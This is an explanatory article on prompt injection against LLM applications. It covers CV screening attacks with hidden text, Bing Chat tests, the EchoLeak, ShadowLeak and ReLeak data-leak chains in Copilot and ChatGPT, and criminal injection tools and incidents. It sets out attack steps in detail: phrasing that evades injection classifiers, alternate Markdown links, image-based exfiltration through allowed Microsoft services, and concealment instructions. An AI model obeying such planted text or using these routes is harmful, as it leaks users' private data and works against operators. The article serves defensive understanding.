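# Prompt Injection: The Security Threat to LLM Applications Identified by NIST and the UK NCSC

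## What prompt injection is and how it works

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text so far. The attacker writes text that the software passes to the model, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the developer or user. The attack takes little technical skill because it can be written in ordinary sentences.

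Public bodies that study prompt injection include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). NIST is a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce. According to IEEE's *Nist Standards*, its standards bind federal agencies under certain statutes and are voluntary for most others. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the UK's national technical authority for cyber security. Its guidance is advisory, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law.

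In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C traces the attack to developers' habit of combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's response as though a firm boundary had separated the two. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for LLM applications.

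### How an application builds its prompt

A prompt is all the text an LLM receives for one response, and the user usually writes only a small part of it. The developer supplies a system prompt that tells the model what its job is and how to behave, and the user adds a request. Many applications then fetch outside content, such as a web page or an email, and add it to the prompt. Software splits the combined text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software adds one token to the end, and the process repeats with the longer text until the response is complete.

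In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison described how developers built early applications on GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, by simply joining strings of text. A translation service could consist of a fixed sentence asking for a translation, followed by whatever the user typed. If the user typed an instruction instead of a sentence to translate, the model received two instructions in a row and might carry out the second.

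Newer models receive more structured input. In the format OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, every message opens with a special marker and a header naming its role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool (results from other software). When instructions conflict, the roles take priority in that order, so a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and tool results come last. OpenAI's example is a question about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence begins with the system and developer messages, including descriptions of the functions the model may use. The user's question follows, then the model's note that it needs the weather function, its request to that function, the result (sunny, 20 degrees), and a marker that opens the model's next turn. All of this, including the markers, is a single sequence of tokens.

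The markers therefore separate roles only as well as the model has learned in training to heed them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in every role's markers in turn, and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as user text. In gpt-oss-20b, style outweighed the label. For the parts written in the style of the model's private reasoning, the classifier assigned an average probability of 85% to reasoning and only 2% to user text.

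Across 1,000 attempts to make a model with access to tools give away data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. Plain injections have nonetheless become unreliable. When Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page, most of the models they tested followed it in 0–2% of attempts, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. Training can apparently get a model to ignore a familiar kind of attack while it still identifies the source of a text largely by how the text sounds.

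### The recruitment example

David C illustrates the attack with a system for recruiters. The developer instructs the model to score each CV against the employer's requirements, and the application adds the CV to the prompt. One candidate has added a sentence to their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview.

That sentence has to stay out of the recruiter's sight and still reach the model. White text on a white page does both. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, list other ways: a font size of one point or less, text placed beyond the edge of the page, and layers in a PDF that text-extraction software reads but a screen does not display. These tricks work because the application does not look at the page as a person would. It extracts the characters, and their colour,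 size and position drop away. In a simple system, as Barach describes in *ResumeShield* (2026), the extracted text then goes straight after the operator's instructions, with nothing to mark where one ends and the other begins. The joined prompt looks like this:

| Position | Who wrote it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | The instruction to score the CV |
| 2 | Employer | The requirements of the job |
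| 3 | Candidate, in visible text | Name, work history, skills |
| 4 | Candidate, in hidden text | The sentence telling the model to approve the CV |

The model receives only the last column, as one sequence. An application that uses role markers can label the CV as outside content, but the CV's visible and hidden text get the same label, which may not stop the model from following instructions in either.

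The model then predicts a response to text that contains two conflicting instructions. If it follows the one hidden in the CV, which a recruiter opening the file would not see, it writes that the candidate is suitable. The application treats this as an assessment, records the approval and adds the candidate to the interview list.

Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, ran a similar scenario with two versions of Qwen 3 30B and three invented candidates for a data science job. With clean CVs, both versions recommended the best candidate, who had a doctorate in computational linguistics. Wirth then hid white text in the CV of the worst candidate, whose only work experience was as a supermarket cashier, and both versions recommended that candidate instead. The standard version made up experience with Python, which a recruiter could have caught by checking the CV. The version that reasons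 step by step before answering wrote a better letter, arguing that a native German speaker would fit most easily into an office in Mannheim. The candidate was a native speaker, and the argument was hard to refute. This qualitative case study of one model family doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, but it suggests that human review is a weaker safeguard than an employer might hope.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of prompt injection on CV rankings in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They added one sentence to one of ten equally qualified CVs and had a model rank all ten, 100 times. An instruction to rate the candidate above all others raised that CV by about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and by a little over two with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A sentence that only praised the candidate had as much effect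 as the instruction with DeepSeek-V3.2, but moved the CV by less than one place with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it had almost disappeared once about 80% of them did.

Praise that sways a model's ranking is milder than a command the model carries out, and counts of real cases depend on whether they include both. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found text hidden to influence screening in 2,030 of them, about 1%. More than 90% of those hid only professional content, such as lists of skills. This practice appears in their data as early as 2019, before screening with LLMs was common. Their percentages imply that roughly 140 CVs, fewer than one in a thousand, contained an instruction to a model. They did not measure whether any of the hidden text worked.

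### Direct and indirect injection

The candidate in the NCSC's example never uses the recruiter's system, so the attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places text in content the application later reads. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the application and types the text into it. Direct attacks usually target the application's operator, whose rules, secrets or reputation are at stake. Indirect attacks can also harm the application's user, who may only have asked for a summary.

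Direct injection became known first. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made its report public on 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Jon Cefalu with that first report. Earlier in September, Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, followed instructions in the sentence instead, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain directions designed to trick it. On 12 September, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

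Three days later, a recruitment start-up launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Users soon got it to repeat its instructions publicly and threaten to overthrow the president. The start-up was only embarrassed, but direct injection can do operators more serious harm. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an August 2023 NCSC post by Martin R, describes MathGPT, an application that turned questions into code and ran the code. A security researcher used MathGPT to get into its host system and extract a secret key.

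Martin R defined prompt injection by what a user types, whereas David C's 2025 definition includes any untrusted content. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if it impersonates a role with more authority.

The wider definition owes much to *Not what you've signed up for*, in which Greshake, Endres and colleagues set out the indirect form in February 2023. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They tested attacks by someone other than the user on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They put instructions in an HTML comment on the page, which browsers do not display, and Bing Chat followed them.

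In one test, hidden instructions told Bing Chat to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather and mentioned being a journalist. Bing Chat asked what the user wrote about and whether it was under a real name or a pen name. It later offered a link to an "exclusive" website whose address contained the name, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker. The instructions had specified the goal but none of these steps. Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat's filters blocked some text when a user typed it in the chat box but not when it came from a web page, because the developers had filtered only the input where they expected attacks.

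### From chatbot to agent

How much an attacker can gain depends on what the application puts into the prompt and what it does with the response. A plain chatbot's prompt contains only the developer's instructions and the conversation, so an outsider has almost no way to inject text except by tricking the user into pasting it. The user can attack the chatbot directly, but would gain little beyond offensive output and a copy of the system prompt.

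An application that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents, or the web, for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This lets the model use information that was not in its training data, but it also means that anyone who can get a document into the collection, or a page into the search results, may end up writing part of the prompt. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results in this way. If the collection also holds private records, the same prompt can contain both those records and the attacker's text.

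An agent is an LLM connected to tools and allowed to take a series of actions towards a goal. The model itself only writes text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs, as in the weather example. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. An injection that changes what the model writes can therefore change what the software does, and each tool result can bring an attacker's text into the prompt.

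Greshake and colleagues tested prompt injection on a mock email assistant they built, which could read messages, look up the user's address book and send mail. An incoming message instructed the model to forward that same message to the user's contacts, and the model did so, which would have spread the attack to any contact with a similar assistant. In another mock application, which could save notes between sessions, the model stored part of the injection in its notes, behaved normally after a reset, and fell under the attacker's control again when the user asked it to read the notes back.

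Both applications ran on prepared content and were not connected to real systems, so the experiments show that the chain of steps was possible but don't measure how often it succeeds. Real products could be harder to attack. Injections aimed at GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, were much less effective inside larger programs.

Martin R warned in 2023 that the risk would grow as LLMs passed data to other applications and services. David C suggests estimating the risk for a given system by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model can call. If a CV screener only sorts candidates, the worst outcome is an undeserved interview. But an attacker could steal a user's private files through an assistant that reads email from strangers, searches those files and can send data out.

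## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, reads email from strangers and searches its user's private files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could obtain confidential information from Copilot by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May and published an advisory on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs released its research the same day.

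*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the fullest account of the attack. Ravia heads the lab that discovered the flaw, and Aim developed a product to block attacks of this kind. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analysed the attack's steps from public documents but did not run the attack. The details therefore depend largely on the discoverers' own account, though Microsoft accepted that the flaw was real and rated it critical.

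### From the mailbox into the prompt

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Its model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. Copilot can read only what the employee can. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but an outsider could add text to the mailbox it draws on by emailing the employee.

That email first had to get past two kinds of filter. Ordinary mail security looks for malware and spam, and this message was plain text with no attachment. Microsoft had also deployed a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and block them before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by wording their instructions as a request to the employee, with no mention of Copilot or AI. Business email is full of requests, so a classifier that blocked every message like this would also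 block a lot of legitimate mail. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real injections to train such classifiers, and that these were scarce.

The email then sat in the employee's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. Search systems of this type commonly convert each passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email about one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that touched on many routine office subjects. They did not know how Copilot's search engine worked, but in their demonstration Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

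Copilot's safeguard at this point was a permissions check, which the email passed because the employee was entitled to read it. Once Copilot had retrieved the stranger's message and internal documents, nothing kept them separate. Reddy and Gujral see this as a breach of least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. They argue that the attack would have failed here if Copilot had not used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects.

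The prompt now contained the employee's question, internal material and the attacker's text. In the email, the attacker asked for the most sensitive information in the surrounding material and specified where in the answer to put it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia suggests that the nearest comparison in older software is a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to read files for it. The attacker could reach anything in the prompt, including earlier parts of the conversation and any documents Copilot had fetched, but no other files.

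Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. The researchers wrote in their email that the reader should never refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the sources it named. This safeguard depended on the same model that the attacker was already steering.

### Out through the answer

Copilot could not send email on its own, so an attacker had to extract the data through Copilot's answer. Copilot wrote its answers in Markdown, a notation that the application converts into formatted text, links and images. A web address can include extra text at its end, and the server that receives a request can log the whole address. If a link points to an attacker's server and ends with a secret, opening it sends the secret to the attacker.

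Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites before the employee saw the answer. But Markdown has several ways to write the same link, and the filter caught only the most common one. A link written another way stayed in the answer, and the attack would succeed if the employee clicked it.

An earlier attack on Copilot required the user to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the flaw, found in February 2024, which let a phishing email make Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into the link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

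An image needs no click, because a browser requests the image from its address as soon as it displays the page. The gap in the link filter applied to images too. The next safeguard was a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load content on a page. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so the browser blocked the request.

The list included many of Microsoft's own services, and some of those will fetch an outside web address on request. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that needed no action from the employee. The browser contacted the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and that service contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address. The employee would have seen at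 most what looked like a broken image.

The link filter checked how a link was written, and the security policy checked which site the browser contacted first. Neither checked whether the address contained confidential data or where the request would end up.

Security researchers call an attack like this "zero-click" because it succeeds without the victim clicking on, opening or approving anything. The employee did have to use Copilot, but any ordinary work question that made it retrieve the email was enough. In the 2023 tests on Bing Chat, by contrast, the user had the attacker's web page open. Warning staff about suspicious links does not protect against a zero-click attack, and Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent this one.

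Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw found in a major AI application. But Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's account, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He expected the same problem wherever a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak's advance was getting through several safeguards in a row without the victim's help. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but Ravia does not report how often it worked.

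### How severe it was, and whether anyone used it

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, or "critical", according to the record at GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave it 7.5, or "high".

Microsoft and the NVD agreed that an attacker could act over a network, with little difficulty, no account and no help from the user, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Microsoft also judged that the damage could extend beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data as well as read it, but the NVD disagreed on both points. In the CVSS formula, both versions get 3.9 points for ease of attack. The NVD's version adds 3.6 for impact, for a score of 7.5. Microsoft's adds 4.7, and the formula multiplies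 the total by 1.08 because the damage extends beyond the component, for a score of 9.3 after rounding up.

Microsoft has scored later Copilot flaws both ways. A flaw from October 2025, listed in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), has the same 9.3 score and the same components as EchoLeak. Microsoft gave a May 2026 flaw, listed in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), a 7.5 after making the same choices that the NVD had made for EchoLeak. A flaw from March 2026, listed in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), needed some action by the user and scored 7.1. Without that requirement, it would have scored 8.2.

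| Flaw | Scored by | User must act | Damage extends beyond the component | Attacker can alter data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | No | Yes | To a small extent | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak | NVD | No | No | No | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-59252 | Microsoft | No | Yes | To a small extent | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-26164 | Microsoft | No | No | No | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Microsoft | Yes | No | To a small extent | 7.1 |

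Where an assessor draws the boundary around an AI assistant can therefore change the base score by almost two points. The base scores also don't reflect how often a model follows an injected instruction, or whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it as not exploited, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the same status on 14 June 2025. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The only known attacks were the researchers' own, so EchoLeak is the "real-world" exploit of Reddy and Gujral's title only in the sense that the product was real. Customers would have had trouble checking for themselves, since the employee saw almost nothing and the final request could come from Microsoft's servers.

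Microsoft took about four months from the first report to fix EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, it did initial work in April 2025 and completed the fix in May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could apply the fix there and customers had nothing to install.

### What the fix left in place

Reddy and Gujral describe two changes to Copilot. It now strips external content of embedded images and of links in the form that had escaped the filter. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in certain situations. The first change closes one route for data to leave. The second is more general, because an email that never enters the prompt cannot influence the answer, but it makes Copilot less useful to people whose work depends on outside mail.

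Neither change affects what the model does with an attacker's text once it is in the prompt. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside content and instructing the model not to obey it, but they don't expect this to prevent a zero-click leak by itself. They have more confidence in strict limits on which addresses the browser may contact. They tested none of these measures, but a limit on addresses, unlike the marking and instructions, still holds when the model has been deceived, though only for the routes it covers.

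*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a similar 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and can be connected to a Gmail account. An email with visually hidden instructions caused the agent to look for sensitive data in the inbox and leak it by visiting a web address that contained it. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so the victim's employer might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and no victims are publicly known.

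Researchers reported more flaws in Copilot in 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one, found by the security company Varonis, that allowed "one-click" theft of email messages, meeting details and login codes. On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak published three new zero-click chains in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The team now works as Cato AI Labs because Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

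All three chains began as EchoLeak had, with an outsider's email that Copilot retrieved while it answered an ordinary question. As Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains, they differed in how the data got out:

- **Images.** Copilot put confidential data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search service Bing passed it on to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar route but needed at least one click.
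- **Generated files.** Copilot created a document containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background and sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody had opened the document.
- **Code.** Copilot can run programs in an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, has no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. This flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4.

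The last two routes rely on abilities an assistant has besides writing an answer. Each such ability needs its own controls on where data can go. The people designing those controls have to think of every route before an attacker does, because an attacker who can already steer the model can leak data through any route the designers missed.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Microsoft had to repair all three flaws, and its protections against prompt injection had blocked none of the chains. Those protections may still have made the attacks harder to develop. Antipov reports that the team used AI agents to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

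Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, the route through generated files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. When the research appeared in December, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

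## Prompt injection in criminal use

Most published prompt injections are the work of researchers testing a system, and there is less evidence of criminal use. Nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak. By December 2026, security companies had found injections on live websites and tools for making more of them on sale in criminal forums, but they had found little evidence that either had produced victims. Hackers seized Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot for access, though specialists disagree on whether that was prompt injection. Thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used one of the exchange's own AI tools, but published accounts don't explain how.

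### Injections on public websites

Researchers can find an injection on a public web page whether or not it ever works. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a web archive that releases monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each.

Google's researchers first searched for phrases common in injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Gemini, Google's own LLM, to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the surrounding text, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the first matches were harmless quotations in research papers, blog posts and security articles explaining injections. Some pages could be hard to classify even for a careful reader. For example, Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, opens its article on injections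 by telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

Most of the injections that remained fell into six groups:

| Type | What the page's author wanted | What Google found |
|---|---|---|
| Prank | A change in the assistant's tone or some other harmless effect | Many cases |
| Guidance | Useful context added to AI summaries of the page | Benign, though easy to adapt for misinformation |
| Marketing | Assistants that recommend one business over its rivals | Some simple, some apparently produced by automated marketing software |
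| Deterrence | AI agents that stay away from the site | Many plain requests, and one lure to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Private data from the assistant's user | A small number, mostly crude |
| Destruction | Deletion of the files on the user's machine | Several sites, with little chance of success |

Google published no totals from its search, so readers cannot work out what share of web pages contain an injection or how the injections divide between pranks, marketing and theft. The study of hireEZ's CVs found injections in fewer than one in a thousand, which is a clearer rate but for a much narrower setting. Google concluded that the malicious injections were unsophisticated. The people who wrote them were mostly individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and they had not adopted the data-theft techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

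Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no underlying numbers and does not say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, so the rise is hard to interpret. The search also missed injections with unusual wording, and it did not cover email (the route into Copilot), most social media, or any site that requires a login or blocks crawlers.

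Another security company, Forcepoint, also found both harmless and malicious injections, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In that article, malicious injections include marketing and deterrence, whereas Google applies the term only to data theft and destruction. The definition used could considerably change the number of injections counted as malicious.

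Advertising platforms use AI to check ads and the pages they lead to. In a case with a clearer criminal purpose, Unit 42 found that the operators of a scam page had hidden text in its code to persuade such a system to approve it. Unit 42 called this the first case of its kind it had observed, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. The team also identified 22 techniques for constructing injections, and one page contained 24 attempts. The hidden text does not show that any reviewing system followed the instructions.

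Other criminals have targeted agents that can spend money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. OffSeq, in a threat listing with the same title, describes two campaigns. In the first, the attackers wrote documentation for a nonexistent Python library and manipulated search results so that agents would find it. They hid payment instructions in parts of the page that a browser does not display, including a block of data intended for search engines. An agent that followed the instructions would pay the attackers $3 by card, or about 0.0012 ether. The second campaign used a web address similar to that of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service.

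A programmer who has asked an agent to find and install software might not question a $3 charge. But the scheme works only if the agent treats the page as genuine and can make payments. The discovery of the page does not show that any agent paid.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a much steeper rise reported by Check Point Research, part of another security company. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July, recorded roughly five times as many detections of indirect prompt injection in May as in March, approaching 1% of all the prompts the company observed.

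This figure counts prompts that a detector flagged, not successful attacks. A flagged prompt could contain a real injection, a security team's own test or an article about prompt injection, and Google's experience suggests that harmless matches can outnumber the rest. Detections could also rise because the detector improved or because customers connected more agents to outside content. As quoted, the figure comes without the number of prompts or confirmed attacks. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and its count is weak evidence of how much crime there is, though it is consistent with Google's smaller increase.

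### Tools for sale

In August 2026 several outlets reported that criminals were building tools for indirect prompt injection. The reports by Cybersecurity Dive and by Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, both go back to a single set of observations, which the email security company Proofpoint published on 28 July. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that writes injections and places them in ordinary-looking files. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, and the products cover four kinds of content:

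- **Emails.** The tool adds white text on a white background, the trick that job applicants use in CVs. In Proofpoint's example the visible message already asks for financial data, and the hidden part is for an AI system that processes the mailbox.
- **PDFs.** A harmless non-disclosure agreement contains an instruction to send the user's spreadsheets to the attacker. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with it, since the file contains no malicious code. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read the text where the tool had put it, though the sellers also offer a white-on-white version.
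- **Calendar invitations.** The injection is written as a meeting agenda. The invitation appeared in the recipient's calendar before the recipient had accepted it, so an assistant asked to summarise the week could read it without any action on the invitation itself.
- **Web pages and advertisements.** The attacker hides instructions in a page or an ad, for instance in the text description attached to an image. Proofpoint's example is aimed at passwords stored in files on the user's computer. Since ads load on other people's sites, an agent could encounter one on a page whose owner has done nothing wrong.

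Proofpoint told Cybersecurity Dive that criminals were exploring and testing these tools, but that it had not found specific attacks using them. Its researchers call the techniques experimental. An advertisement is also poor evidence that a product works, because the seller wants customers and buyers cannot easily check the claims.

Proofpoint says criminals have been slow to adopt prompt injection because deceiving people still works well. A phishing email can work on anyone with a mailbox, while an injection needs a victim whose AI assistant reads the message, follows its instructions and has access to something valuable. Proofpoint expects more criminals to adopt the technique as companies deploy more of these assistants. Google makes a similar argument about when the attacks become worthwhile for criminals, and adds that attackers can now automate the work with their own AI agents.

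### The Instagram takeovers

Criminals gained far more from Meta's AI Support Assistant, a chatbot that Meta introduced in March 2026 and connected to its account recovery system. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), word spread on Telegram on 31 May that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing Instagram account during a password reset. An attacker gave the assistant the target's username and an address the attacker controlled, then passed on the confirmation code.

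Some attackers posted pro-Iranian images from the Obama White House's dormant account and from that of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Others stole valuable short usernames and advertised them for sale on Telegram. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta announced on 1 June that it had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. The total number of victims is unclear, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Tricked Meta’s AI Support Bot Into Hijacking Instagram Accounts*.

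These victims were real, but whether the attack counts as prompt injection is disputed. The Pwnie Awards, satirical prizes given by security researchers, named the episode the year's "Most Epic Fail", and the list in Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026) calls it prompt injection. Willison (2026), who coined the term, thought it barely qualified. In the exchange he quotes, the attacker asks for the change without trying to override the developer's instructions or pose as someone with more authority. Meta had let a chatbot take a stranger through the whole recovery process.

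Willison's reading fits the published exchange better, because the assistant did what Meta had built it to do, but for someone who did not own the account. Software that required proof of ownership before changing an email address would have stopped the takeovers however the attacker phrased the request. The case still counts as direct injection under a broader definition that includes any typed text that makes an application act against its operator's wishes. Under that definition, it would be among the most damaging on record.

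### The Binance theft

Binance lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026 and published an incident report five days later. Constantin (2026) describes the sequence of events in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and claimed to represent a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the company's supposed chief executive, they asked the engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.

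On 20 October the attackers used the infected computer "together with an internal AI tool", as Constantin puts it, to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and they then moved on to bitcoin and others. By 3 November companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

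Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, likewise attributes the theft to a compromised computer and an internal AI tool. Neither account describes any injected text, or says what the tool was or what it did for the attackers. Several explanations fit:

- The attackers may have used the engineer's account to give the tool ordinary requests, which it carried out with access the engineer already had. That would be misuse of a stolen account.
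- They may have talked the tool past its restrictions, which would be direct prompt injection.
- They may have planted text in code or messages that the tool later read while working for the two developers. That would be indirect prompt injection, of the kind researchers have long warned about.
- They may have taken passwords stored by the tool, without needing to deceive a model at all.

Nothing in the public record favours any of these over the others, so the theft is not a confirmed case of prompt injection. Even if an injection helped the attackers on 20 October, they moved the money with stolen credentials and a script.

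Security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. His point holds under all four explanations, because a tool with access to many colleagues' systems is useful to anyone who takes over one employee's computer. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Binance has hired three security firms to review its procedures, so more detail may follow.

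### Why incidents are hard to count

To confirm a prompt injection, an investigator needs the text the model received and a record of what it did next. Many applications may not keep both. Without them, a leak caused by an injection can look like a model's mistake or an employee's carelessness. Attackers can also try to remove the evidence. In Proofpoint's example, the calendar invitation includes an instruction for the agent to delete the injected prompt after uploading the data.

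The actions often look legitimate. An agent works through its user's account, so the records may show the user opening a file, sending an email or paying $3 for a software library. In the Instagram case, Meta's own support system made the change. Security software that looks for unfamiliar programs or failed logins has little to detect.

Criminal use is also hard to measure because an automated count would treat a researcher's demonstration and a thief's attack alike. Rein Daelman of Aikido Security submitted hidden instructions to the public code repository of Google's Gemini CLI, a tool for programmers, and got an agent there to leak secret access keys. Google fixed the flaw within four days. Daelman was demonstrating the problem, but a thief could have submitted the same text.

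Public reporting is also uneven. The Instagram takeovers came to light quickly because the attackers defaced well-known accounts and shared their method on Telegram. Someone who copied a company's files would have every reason to hide it, and the company might never learn that its assistant had been involved. The security firms that publish figures count different things, from web pages to flagged prompts, so their figures cannot be combined to estimate how many people or organisations have been harmed.

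## How NIST classifies prompt injection

Security companies' counts of prompt injection differ partly because the companies define it differently. NIST defines it in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks exploiting the way AI systems learn from data. The taxonomy names and groups the kinds of attack and reviews defences, so that later standards and guides can use the same terms. Following it is voluntary.

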